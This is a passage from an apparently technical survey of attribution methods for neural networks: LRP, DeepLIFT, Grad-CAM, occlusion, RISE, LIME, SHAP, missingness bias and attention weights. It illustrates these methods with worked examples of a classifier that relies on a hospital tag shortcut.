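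Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, treat this choice more formally. They prove that each classical rule is the unique solution of an optimisation problem. The solution is the flow that conserves relevance and whose proportions at each unit match a chosen reference, such as all the contributions or only the positive ones. The theorem does not specify which reference to use, and they state that it does not guarantee a faithful result.

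### When the basic rule equals gradient times input

In a network of ReLU units and weighted sums, the basic rule gives the same attributions as gradient times input. To see why, let gk be the slope of the score with respect to the value of unit k, and suppose that Rk = ak × gk. This is true at the output, where the relevance is the score and the slope is 1. If unit k is on, its value ak equals zk, so the two cancel in the basic rule:

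Rj = sum over k of (aj × wjk / ak) × ak × gk = aj × (sum over k of wjk × gk) = aj × gj.

The last step applies the chain rule, summing over the units that are on. The same relation therefore holds one layer down, and so on to the input. Max-pooling preserves it because all the relevance goes to the largest value. The argument requires either including the bias in the denominator or using a network without biases. It can also fail for other nonlinear functions. Gibaru and Nyiri found that the equality did not hold in ConvNeXt-Tiny, whose hidden values can be negative.

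LRP's basic rule can give erratic or discontinuous explanations on a ReLU network, although *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that LRP avoids them because it does not rely on gradients. Gibaru and Nyiri tested VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, by adding noise with a standard deviation of only 0.00001 to the image. The basic rule's map changed by 1.5 percent, while the maps from the other rules changed by 0.06 to 0.11 percent. They also proved that the positive-only rule stays continuous where a ReLU switches on, although every rule's map can change abruptly when a different input becomes the largest in a max-pooling layer.

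The basic rule also has the saturation problem. In the tag example at (1,1), the ReLU's value is 0, so it contributes nothing to the output, and the output's bias of 1 takes all the relevance. The features get (0,0). The positive-only rule gives the same result here, but another network with the same scores changes it:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1).

At (1,1) the two units have the values 2 and 1. Only the first contributes positively to the output, so the positive-only rule assigns it the whole relevance of 1 and then splits this equally between the inputs, giving (0.5, 0.5). The basic rule still gives (0,0), like the gradient. The positive-only rule therefore violates implementation invariance, because whether it reveals the tag depends on how the network represents the function.

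### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar and colleagues, who drew the network behind the tag example, designed DeepLIFT to handle saturation. It compares each unit's value for the input with its value for a baseline. If the sum entering a ReLU differs by Δz between the two, and the unit's value differs by Δa, the rescale rule uses

m = Δa / Δz

in place of the slope. The backward pass multiplies by weights as usual, and the final step multiplies the result for each feature by xi − bi, the difference between input and baseline.

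In the tag example with baseline (0,0), the sum entering the ReLU is 1 at the baseline and −1 at (1,1), so Δz = −2. The ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0, so Δa = −1 and m = Δa/Δz = 0.5. The score subtracts the ReLU's output, so m is multiplied by −1, and then by each feature's weight of −1, which gives 0.5 for each feature. Both features differ from the baseline by 1, so the attributions are (0.5, 0.5), although the gradient at (1,1) is zero. They add up to 1, the difference between the scores at (1,1) and the baseline.

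Integrated gradients gave the same answer because m is the ReLU's average slope on the straight path from baseline to input, so the two methods agree exactly in a network with one hidden layer. DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass, while integrated gradients needs dozens or hundreds. In deeper networks, DeepLIFT multiplies the average slopes of successive layers, which generally gives a different result from averaging their product, so equivalent networks can get different attributions. Sarpong and Commey note that DeepLIFT converges to integrated gradients when the steps between inputs are small. Like integrated gradients, DeepLIFT is sensitive to the baseline, and with the tag-only baseline (0,1) it attributes nothing to either feature.

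### Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM

It is also possible to stop the backward pass before it reaches the pixels. Class activation mapping, or CAM, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, where the filters tend to respond to whole objects or parts of objects. It requires a network that averages each feature map Ak over all positions and then computes the score as a weighted sum of the averages, with weights w1, ..., wK, plus a constant. The heatmap at position p is

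w1 × A1(p) + ... + wK × AK(p).

The average of this map over all positions equals the score minus the constant, so the map shows exactly how much each position contributed to the score at the last layer.

Few networks end in this way, so Selvaraju and colleagues generalised the method as Grad-CAM. It replaces the weights with averaged gradients and removes negative values from the result:

αk = average over all positions p of ∂f/∂Ak(p)

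map(p) = ReLU(α1 × A1(p) + ... + αK × AK(p)).

If the network has the form that CAM requires, αk is wk divided by the number of positions, so the two maps differ only in scale and in that one has no negative values.

Grad-CAM maps are coarse because the last feature maps are small. In ResNet-50, another common image classifier, they measure 7 by 7, so each cell corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels in the usual 224-by-224 image. Software enlarges and smooths the grid, which makes it look more precise than it is. Each cell also draws on an area of the image much larger than its own block. A small hospital tag might appear as a blur that also covers the patient's shoulder. Averaging the gradients across positions loses further information, since a filter whose response would raise the score in one corner and lower it in another can get a weight near zero.

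Saturation affects Grad-CAM as well. Suppose one feature map responds to the sign of disease and another to the tag, and the later layers combine them as in the tag example. When both are present, the gradients are zero, so both feature maps get zero weight and the Grad-CAM heatmap is blank.

A variant called guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged map by a guided backpropagation map to add detail, but that detail is only as trustworthy as guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM itself remains in common use. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compared attribution maps with people's eye movements, using Grad-CAM and two related methods for convolutional networks and versions of LRP for newer designs such as transformers. Such a comparison measures how human-like a map looks, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

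### Maps that redraw the image

Sharp maps can be misleading if the sharpness comes from the image. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) observed that guided backpropagation produces almost the same map for every class. They then proved that for a convolutional network with entirely random weights, which has learned nothing, the guided backpropagation map is approximately the input image if the network has enough filters.

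The proof depends on which filters the backward pass lets through. At a given patch of the image, a ReLU is on only if its filter, treated as a vector, points in roughly the same direction as the patch. The average of many such filters therefore points in the direction of the patch. The ordinary gradient adds these filters with random positive and negative weights from the layer above, so they cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive weights, so the filters don't cancel and their sum recovers the patch. For filters of size 3 by 3 by 3, on the order of a thousand bring the error below 0.1. Deconvolution gives noise in the simplest random network, but behaves much like guided backpropagation once max-pooling is added, because the positions that max-pooling selects are mostly those where the ReLU was on.

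The theorem by Nie and colleagues makes it hard to treat a crisp outline as evidence that the network learned to use the outlined object. However, trained filters are not random, and Nie and colleagues describe the recovery in practice as partial.

### Rules that lose the later layers

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found a related fault in LRP's positive-only rule, which multiplies the list of relevances at each layer by a matrix with no negative entries. A hypothetical network might have two units in every layer, with each unit passing three quarters of its relevance to the unit directly below it and one quarter to the other. An explanation of class A starts with relevance (1, 0) and one of class B with (0, 1). After one layer they are (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75). After five they are about (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52), and after ten they would be hard to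 tell apart.

Sixt and colleagues prove that this happens generally. Under mild conditions, a product of more and more non-negative matrices converges to a matrix of rank 1, which has the form C = cγᵀ for two fixed lists of numbers c and γ. Multiplying C by any list v gives

Cv = (γ1v1 + ... + γnvn) × c.

The result is a multiple of c, whatever v was. People rescale maps before viewing them, so the multiple makes no difference, and the starting relevances, which identify the class, no longer affect the picture. The last layers have the least influence on the map, even though they determine what the network predicts.

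To see how far this happens in real networks, they started the backward pass from random relevances and measured the cosine similarity of the results, where 1 means exactly the same direction. They tested a six-layer network, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Nearly all the modified rules reached at least 0.99, including guided backpropagation, deconvolution and the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1. In the six-layer network, the positive-only rule was already within a millionth of 1. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, it gave practically identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

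The basic LRP rule and DeepLIFT avoided this convergence because they allow negative shares. If each unit in the two-unit network passed on 1.5 times its relevance directly and −0.5 times to the other unit, the difference between classes A and B would double at every layer instead of halving. After five layers, class A would have (16.5, −15.5) and class B the reverse. The classes stay distinct, but the numbers become large and nearly cancel, which is the usual problem with the basic rule. DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets each affect the other at negative weights. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged too. Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM avoid convergence because they use the true gradient.

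Using different rules in different layers helps only partly. With the basic rule in the final layers of VGG-16 and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers, the later layers could brighten or dim whole regions of the map but could not change which details were highlighted within them. Another remedy subtracts the map for all other classes from the map for the chosen class. This highlights the difference between classes but does not stop the convergence.

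Sixt and colleagues suggest that the fault went unnoticed because the standard image collections show one kind of object per picture, and because people can easily blame the network for a strange map. They also say the fault may not matter for some uses, such as finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local details are informative and nothing in the image counts as evidence against the disease. It would matter when checking whether a network relies on a hospital tag, because early filters respond strongly to bright lettering, so a positive-only map could highlight the tag even if the later layers had learned to ignore it.

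### The defence of relevance propagation

Binder, Weber and colleagues, who include several of LRP's originators, replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) to the finding that LRP maps barely change when the later layers are randomised. They point out that noisy maps score well on the measure of change, since a map of random dots would change completely. They also argue that some stability is correct, because if the early layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can make it relevant, whether trained or random. When they blurred the highlighted parts of 1,000 photographs, guided backpropagation and several LRP rules identified the regions that mattered to the network's output much better than the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients.

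Gibaru and Nyiri's measurements on VGG-16 support both sides. Their blurring test scores a map by comparing the effects of blurring the least relevant patches first and blurring the most relevant first. Higher scores are better, and a random map scores about zero. They also correlated the map for the predicted class with the map for the runner-up class. A correlation of 1 means the pixels have the same order of relevance in both maps.

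| Rule | Share of the score taken by biases | Blurring test | Correlation between the two classes' maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (gradient times input) | 92% | 0.053 | 0.76 |
| Positive-only | 16% | 0.431 | 1.00 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1, adjusted to conserve relevance | 32% | 0.431 | 1.00 |

The basic rule does badly on blurring because its positive and negative values alternate from pixel to pixel and cancel within a patch. The other two rules do well but give the same ranking for both classes. These results are compatible if the photographs contain one main object, since a map that highlights the strongest responses will then highlight the region the prediction depends on, without showing which class that region supports. Binder and colleagues explain in their reply why maps should share some structure, but not why a cat and a dog in one photograph should get the same map.

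Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, extend the image-recovery result to a family of rules that includes guided backpropagation and the positive-only rule. They conclude that these maps show the information from the input that the network uses, rather than a score for each pixel. This is weaker than the original claim for LRP, that it divides up the score for a particular class. A developer who sees the tag highlighted under "diseased" can also compute the map for "healthy". If the two maps look alike, they are evidence that the network detects the tag, but not that the tag counts towards the diagnosis.

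## Removing or changing parts of the input

Covering part of an X-ray and running the network again directly tests whether that part affects the network's diagnosis. Perturbation methods do this systematically, and differ mainly in which parts they remove together and what they replace them with.

### Covering one part at a time

The simplest perturbation method is occlusion. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used it to find out whether a classifier recognised objects or relied on their surroundings. They moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The attribution of part i is the fall in the score when the square covers it:

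ai = f(x) − f(x with part i covered).

In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, covering the dog's face sharply reduced the probability of "Pomeranian" and made "tennis ball" the most likely class. In a photograph of a car, the most active feature map responded to the lettering on the car, but the classifier's output depended most on a wheel. Occlusion can therefore distinguish what a network detects from what its output depends on, which some of the backward-pass maps could not do. However, it requires running the network many times. Moving a 64-by-64 square 8 pixels at a time across a 224-by-224 image takes 441 runs.

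In the tag example, occlusion fails for the sick patient from the tagging hospital. Removing the sign of disease gives f(0,1) = 1 and removing the tag gives f(1,0) = 1. Neither change lowers the score, so the attributions are (0,0), even though removing both features lowers the score by 1.

Removing features one at a time can't reveal the effect of a feature that another can replace. The two zeros are correct measurements, but a developer would be wrong to conclude from them that the network ignores the tag. Real images may contain many such substitutes. One hospital's X-rays might share a tag, a border and a typical exposure, and if a network can recognise the hospital from any one of these, its output will barely change when one is removed. Removing a larger square helps only if the substitutes are next to each other.

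### Random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, remove about half of the image at a time, in thousands of random patterns. Each pattern is a mask M, with the value 1 where it keeps a pixel and 0 where it turns the pixel black. The attribution of a pixel p is the average score over the masks that keep it:

ap = average of f(x ⊙ M) over all masks with M(p) = 1,

where ⊙ multiplies each pixel by the mask's value there.

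Petsiuk and colleagues make each mask from a grid of 7 by 7 cells, keeping each cell with probability one half. They then enlarge the grid to the size of the image, which softens the edges between cells, and shift it by a random amount. Switching every pixel on or off independently would allow too many masks to sample well, and the resulting speckle could itself disrupt the network's output. They used 4,000 masks per image for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, but the maps still contained some noise from the sampling.

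In the tag example, every mask that keeps the sign of disease or the tag gives a score of 1, so RISE gives (1,1) and the tag is visible. A third feature that the network ignored would get 0.75, the average score over all four combinations of the other two, so a value is meaningful only in comparison with the rest of the map.

*RISE* includes an example of debugging. ResNet-50 detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the saliency map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data may have contained few black sheep.

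### Optimised masks

Instead of averaging over thousands of masks, Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for a single informative one. Their mask m gives each pixel a value between 1 (keep) and 0 (remove). The deletion version of the search minimises

λ × [sum over pixels of (1 − m(p))] + f(x after masking with m).

The first term penalises each pixel removed, and the second is the score that remains. λ sets how far the score must fall to justify removing one more pixel. The preservation version looks for the smallest region that keeps the score high, by minimising λ × [sum of m(p)] − f(x after masking with m). The search uses gradient descent, which adjusts the mask in small steps along the slope. It therefore requires the network's gradients, unlike occlusion and RISE. Fong and Vedaldi used 300 steps.

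The two versions can differ in whether they reveal a shortcut. In the tag example with λ = 0.3, the deletion version gives a total of 1 for removing nothing. Removing one feature adds a penalty of 0.3 and leaves the score at 1, for a total of 1.3. Removing both adds a penalty of 0.6 and lowers the score to 0, for a total of 0.6, so the best mask removes both features and reveals the tag. In the preservation version, keeping one feature gives 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, while keeping both gives 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so the best mask keeps just one feature, and it can be either one. If it keeps the sign of disease, the explanation shows what a radiologist would hope to see and doesn't reveal the model's use of the tag.

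The result also depends on where the search starts. At (1,1) the score has saturated, so a search starting from the whole image would have no slope to follow and would never remove anything. Fong and Vedaldi start from a circular mask in the centre of the image, large enough to cause 99 percent of the drop in score that would come from blurring the whole image.

A search over masks also tends to find patterns that confuse the network. One mask drew swirls along the rim of a cup, and another added sharp marks to the sky instead of removing the pole that the network was supposed to recognise. To prevent this, Fong and Vedaldi compute a coarse mask of 28 by 28 cells, add a penalty for irregular shapes, and shift the image slightly at random during the search. With these precautions, the mask for a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce" removed a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. Blurring each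 object by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more, and the training images for the class seemed to contain more spoons than jars.

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, criticised the original objective because it adds a score, an area and a measure of smoothness, which have no common unit. Different settings therefore give different masks, with no clear way to compare them. The paper's method fixes the area instead. For each of several areas from 5 to 80 percent of the image, it finds the smooth mask that preserves the highest score, then reports the smallest area whose mask reaches a chosen score. For a photograph of a porcupine, about 15 percent of the image scored higher than the whole. The same search can select feature maps inside a network instead of pixels. Fixing the area does not solve the problem of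 substitutes, because the smallest sufficient region needs to include only one of them.

### LIME

Local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, or LIME, approximate the network's response to masked inputs by a weighted sum. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first divide an image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. They draw random masks, grey out the superpixels that each mask removes, and record the network's output. Let zi be 1 if a mask keeps superpixel i and 0 if it doesn't. LIME fits

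g(z) = c + w1z1 + ... + wdzd

to the recorded outputs by minimising

sum over masks of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²,

and the weights wi are the attributions. The factor π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) counts a mask less the further its result is from the original image, where D is the distance and σ determines how quickly the influence declines. Ribeiro and colleagues also limit the number of nonzero weights, to ten in their image examples, so that people can take in the explanation.

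The tag example has four masks, and the table shows the fit when all four count equally.

| Sign of disease kept, z1 | Tag kept, z2 | Score | Fitted value, 0.25 + 0.5z1 + 0.5z2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |

Each feature gets 0.5, which is the average score when it is kept (1) minus the average score when it is removed (0.5). Every fitted value is off by 0.25, because no weighted sum can represent the rule that either feature alone is enough.

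This result depends on weighting all masks equally. If each removed feature instead cuts a mask's weight to a tenth, the fit depends mostly on masks close to the original image, where the score hardly changes, and each feature gets only 0.09. As σ shrinks further, LIME's values approach zero, which is the value occlusion gives. A smaller σ makes the explanation more local but less likely to reveal a shortcut that has a substitute.

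For text, the parts removed or changed are words. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 percent accuracy on test data. LIME showed that the classifier, which was not a neural network, relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", most of which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism group.

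In 2016, LIME took about ten minutes to explain one image classified by Google's Inception network. Faster hardware has shortened this, but LIME still has to run the network once for each mask, often a thousand times or more. Ribeiro and colleagues also describe a network fault that LIME could not explain in terms of superpixels. If a network labels any sepia photograph "retro", every superpixel contains the evidence, so the presence or absence of particular superpixels does not explain the label.

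### Shapley values and SHAP

Because LIME's attributions depend on a weighting that its users choose, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, looked for a weighting that follows from stated requirements. They used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Let v(S) be the score when only the features in the set S are present. The Shapley value of feature i, out of d features, is

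φi = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i added) − v(S)],

where |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is what feature i adds to the score when the features in S are already there. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore what a feature adds on average if the features arrive in random order.

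In the tag example, the sign of disease and the tag can be added in either order. Whichever comes first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing, so each gets an average of 0.5.

Lundberg and Lee call the resulting attributions SHAP values. They show that, for a given v, Shapley values are the only attributions that satisfy completeness, give zero to any feature missing from the original input, and are consistent. Consistency means that if a network changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of other features, that feature's attribution does not fall.

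Kernel SHAP, the version for any kind of model, obtains these values with a fit like LIME's. For a mask that keeps k of the d features, it uses the weight

π(z) = (d − 1) / [C(d, k) × k × (d − k)],

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of d. The weight is infinite when the mask keeps everything or nothing, so the fit must match the score exactly in those two cases. In the tag example, this forces c = 0 and w1 + w2 = 1, and the other two masks, which have equal weight, then make each feature's share 0.5. With ten features, a mask that keeps only one has 70 times the weight of a mask that keeps five. LIME's usual weighting also favours masks that keep nearly everything, but not those that keep almost nothing.

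Computing Shapley values exactly requires the model's score for all 2^d subsets of the d features. That is about a million runs for 20 features and 10^15 for an image with 50 superpixels. Estimating them needs fewer runs: add the features in several random orders and average how much each one changes the score. Each order takes d + 1 runs, so 100 orders of 50 superpixels take about 5,000. The typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders. In the tag example, 100 random orders would give the tag an attribution of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.05. Kernel SHAP usually needs fewer runs for the same accuracy, as Lundberg and Lee found, because it estimates all the attributions together.

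An average over combinations loses some information. The table compares the tag example with another network whose score is x1 × x2, so it outputs "diseased" only if both features are present. Each pair gives the attributions to the sign of disease and the tag for the input (1,1).

| Method | Either feature is enough | Both features are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| RISE | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
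| LIME, equal weights | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Shapley values | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

LIME and Shapley values reveal the tag in both networks but don't distinguish the networks from each other. Nor does RISE once a viewer rescales the map, because in both networks the two features score 0.25 higher than an irrelevant one. Occlusion does distinguish them, and adding it takes little extra work. A feature with a high Shapley value and no effect under occlusion probably has a substitute, so a developer has reason to look for the other feature before trying to fix the network.

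### What takes the place of a missing feature

Removing a feature is straightforward in the tag example, where 0 means that the feature is absent, but no pixel value means that a pixel is absent. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 explanation methods differ only in how they remove features, which output they observe, and how they summarise the results. It lists more than ten ways to remove features.

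The easiest way to fill the gap is with a constant colour, but this can introduce new evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval piece of photograph on a plain background, which a classifier may take for a balloon. Blurring avoids sharp edges and hides fine detail, such as the lettering on a hospital tag, but large objects like mountains remain recognisable. Covert and colleagues argue that blurring does not fully remove a feature, since the output can still depend on it. A second network can instead generate a plausible filling from the surroundings.

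The remaining techniques mostly replace missing features with values from the data, and here the main choice is between marginal and conditional replacement. Write xS for the values of the features that remain. Marginal replacement takes the other values from random examples, whether or not they fit with xS:

v(S) = average of f(xS, values of the missing features from a random example).

Conditional replacement uses only examples that agree with xS:

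v(S) = average of f(X) over examples X with XS = xS.

As Sarpong and Commey explain, the two kinds of replacement agree in general only if the features are independent. In the data behind the tag example, the features are as dependent as possible, since half of the examples are (0,0) and half are (1,1). The table shows Shapley values for (1,1) under both kinds of replacement, for the faulty network and for a sound one that ignores the tag.

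| Network | Marginal: sign of disease, tag | Conditional: sign of disease, tag |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty, min(1, x1 + x2) | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Sound, x1 | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |

With marginal replacement, the tag gets no credit in the sound network, which is the right result for debugging. With conditional replacement, the tag gets half of the credit even though the network never uses it, because every image with a tag comes from a sick patient. The two networks then look the same, so someone might retrain the sound one to stop it using a tag that it already ignores.

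Covert and colleagues nevertheless favour conditional replacement. They show that only conditional replacement is consistent with the standard axioms of probability, and that the resulting attributions measure how much information each feature carries about the output. This is useful for learning about the data, but a developer who wants to know what the network computes needs to break the link between the features, as marginal replacement does. Values described as SHAP may use either kind of replacement, because Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional averages, while the standard software uses marginal ones by default.

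Filling a removed region with generated content resembles conditional replacement and can fail in the same way. If every image of a diseased lung in the training data contained a tag, an image generator trained on that data may put the tag back when someone removes it.

### Missingness bias

Marginal replacement and grey or black patches produce inputs unlike anything in the network's training data, so the output may change because the image looks strange rather than because evidence has been removed. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) call this missingness bias.

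In one experiment, ResNet-50 classified ImageNet photographs with 16-by-16-pixel patches blacked out. As more patches were removed, its predictions shifted towards a few classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", that describe the pattern of black squares. Even removing the least relevant patches first soon changed the prediction, and with a quarter of the image gone, most of the wrong predictions had little to do with the photograph. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) includes similar cases, such as a panda whose predicted class changed to soccer ball and a corgi whose predicted class changed to doormat.

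To test how the fill colour affects explanations, Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different colours. The patches that LIME ranked highest with one colour matched those it ranked highest with another hardly more often than randomly chosen patches would. Removing the highest-ranked patches also changed the predictions about as quickly as removing random ones.

A vision transformer largely avoided the problem. This design splits an image into patches and processes them as a set of separate items called tokens, so Jain and colleagues could leave out a patch's token and didn't need a fill colour. The transformer's prediction stayed the same even with large parts of the image missing, and it changed much faster when they removed the patches that LIME ranked highest than when they removed random ones. Retraining ResNet-50 on images with half of their patches blacked out also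 made it more stable, but retraining produces a different network from the one that needed explaining.

In March 2026, Sridhar, Xue and Wong, in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026), proposed a much cheaper correction. They measure the bias by comparing how often a model predicts each class on complete inputs, p1 to pC, and on masked inputs, q1 to qC:

bias = q1 × log(q1/p1) + ... + qC × log(qC/pC).

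The bias is zero if masking doesn't change how often the network predicts each class. A network that classifies half of the complete images and 90 percent of the masked ones as "healthy" has a bias of 0.37.

Their correction, MCal, replaces the model's list of class scores z with Wz + b. The model stays fixed, and training adjusts only the matrix W and the list b so that the corrected output for a masked input matches the model's output for the complete input. Training took at most five seconds in tests with different amounts of training data. They fit a separate correction for each proportion of missing features.

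Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on eight medical data sets. A vision transformer classified brain scans, chest X-rays and tissue samples, the language model Llama-3.1-8B answered two sets of exam questions, and XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, handled three tables of patient data. On one image set, the bias was 0.170 with black patches, 0.097 with patches of the average colour, and 0.009 with MCal. On one table, MCal reduced the bias from 0.102 to 0.00002. Retraining on masked inputs left a bias of 0.0007 to 0.027 on the image sets and about 0.006 on the tables, but 0.15 to 0.17 on the exam questions. XGBoost's built-in handling of missing values increased the bias on two tables.

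The explanations for the brain scans were also checked. After correction, the patches that LIME and SHAP ranked highest preserved the model's original answer better on their own.

These results suggest that much of the bias is a simple shift towards certain classes. However, the measure uses only overall frequencies, so a model whose errors on masked inputs cancelled out would appear unbiased. Much of MCal's advantage over retraining comes from fitting a separate correction for each proportion of missing features. With a single correction for all proportions, it usually did worse than retraining. MCal is also trained to restore the answer "tumour" even for masks that cover the tumour, so it may reduce real effects of missing evidence along with artificial ones.

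### Masking passages of a prompt

A language model's answer may draw on a long prompt, such as a set of documents followed by a question. To find which passages the answer depends on, a developer can keep the answer fixed, remove passages from the prompt, and measure how much less likely the answer becomes. The score is usually the logarithm of the answer's probability. If the answer consists of the tokens y1, ..., yn, which for text are words or pieces of words, then

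f(prompt) = log P(y1 | prompt) + log P(y2 | prompt, y1) + ... + log P(yn | prompt, y1, ..., yn−1).

Petsiuk and colleagues used single terms of this kind, without the logarithm, to explain image captions. For the caption "A horse and carriage on a city street", they masked the image and recorded the probability of each word given the words before it, which produced separate maps for "horse" and "carriage". For a text prompt, the developer can apply occlusion, LIME or Shapley values as before, with passages in place of image regions.

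Each mask requires one run, because a model can compute the probabilities of a fixed answer in a single pass without generating it again. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens in 40 equal passages, removing each passage in turn takes 40 runs and 390,000 tokens of input. A thousand random masks that each keep half of the passages use about 5 million tokens, or 500 times the original prompt. Exact Shapley values would need about a trillion runs. Removing each token in turn would take 10,000 runs and about 100 million tokens, so it makes sense to start with passages and then test individual words only in those that affect the answer.

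Removing one document at a time has the same weakness as in the tag example. If two documents both contain the answer, removing either one alone has little effect, and a developer might wrongly conclude that the model used neither. The model may also have learned the fact in training, in which case it can give the same answer even with every document removed.

Text also has its own form of missingness bias. Deleting a passage changes the position of everything after it, and replacing it with a placeholder adds a strange word to the prompt. Sridhar and colleagues replaced words with the string "UNKWORDS" and found that even retraining left considerable bias on the exam questions. They also applied LIME to a question about a drug's side effects that they put to GPT-4o-mini, which is available only through an online service. After their correction, "hematuria" (blood in the urine) and "pain"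 became more important and "suprapubic" less so. This change seems medically sensible, which is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness, and they call for further tests of both.

*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) compared Kernel SHAP with integrated gradients on DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Kernel SHAP needed more computation and was less stable than integrated gradients. Its attributions varied between runs and changed with the input format and the choice of background examples. The comparison was qualitative and judged faithfulness partly by whether the highlighted words seemed sensible, so the finding about stability is more informative than the ranking of the methods.

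However, integrated gradients cannot be used on a model available only through an online service. Masking still works if the service returns the probabilities of a given answer. If it returns only text, the developer must generate new answers for each mask and compare them with the original, which costs more and adds random variation when the model samples its words.

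## Attention weights and attribution inside transformers

Transformers are the networks behind most current language models, and each run produces numbers that look like attributions. At each position in a text, an operation called attention gives a weight to every token available to that position, and the weights add up to 1. A developer can display these weights as a heatmap without a backward pass or masking. In 2019, language researchers disagreed sharply about whether such a heatmap explains the model's output.

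### What attention computes

Each token j has a key vector kj and a value vector vj, and the position that is collecting information has a query vector q. If the keys and queries contain m numbers each, then

αj = exp(q · kj / √m) / [exp(q · k1 / √m) + ... + exp(q · kn / √m)]

output = α1v1 + ... + αnvn.

The output is a weighted average of the value vectors, to which token j contributes αjvj. The weight αj alone is not a reliable measure of token j's importance, because a token with a large weight and a value vector near zero adds almost nothing to the output.

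Suppose a version of the tag example has two tokens, one for the sign of disease and one for the hospital tag. They always appear together in the training data, so training might well give them the same value vector v. With weights of 0.9 on the disease token and 0.1 on the tag token, the output is 0.9v + 0.1v = v. Swapping the weights still gives v, so the score is the same, but the first heatmap would highlight the disease and the second the tag. Removing either token and rescaling the remaining weight to 1 also gives v. Either token is therefore enough to produce the score, which neither heatmap shows.

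### The dispute of 2019

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, set two requirements for attention weights to count as a faithful explanation. The weights should agree with other measures of importance, and moving weight to different words should change the prediction. Jain and Wallace tested networks that turn each word into a vector and pass an attention-weighted average of these vectors to a classifier. Most produced the vectors with a BiLSTM, which reads the text in both directions, so each word's vector can carry information from all the others. The tasks included judging film reviews, diagnosing patients from hospital records and answering questions.

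"Attention is not Explanation" measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Across the tasks, the average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 between attention weights and gradients, and from 0.05 to 0.44 between attention weights and the effect of leaving out each word. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, attention weights agreed much more closely with gradients, with averages of 0.48 to 0.84. This suggests that the BiLSTM's mixing of words causes most of the disagreement. A heatmap that highlights "waste" shows the weight on the vector at that position, which may contain information from much of the review.

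Jain and Wallace don't treat gradients as the correct answer, with good reason, because saturation can make them misleading. But on nearly every task, gradient scores and scores from leaving words out agreed with each other more than either did with attention weights.

To test the second requirement, they shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times while keeping the word vectors fixed. The output often barely changed, even when one word had held most of the weight. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing a classifier's output by at most 0.01. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", but the output was the same. The main exception was predictions that a patient had diabetes. A few telling words probably determined those predictions, and moving weight away from these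 words changed the output considerably.

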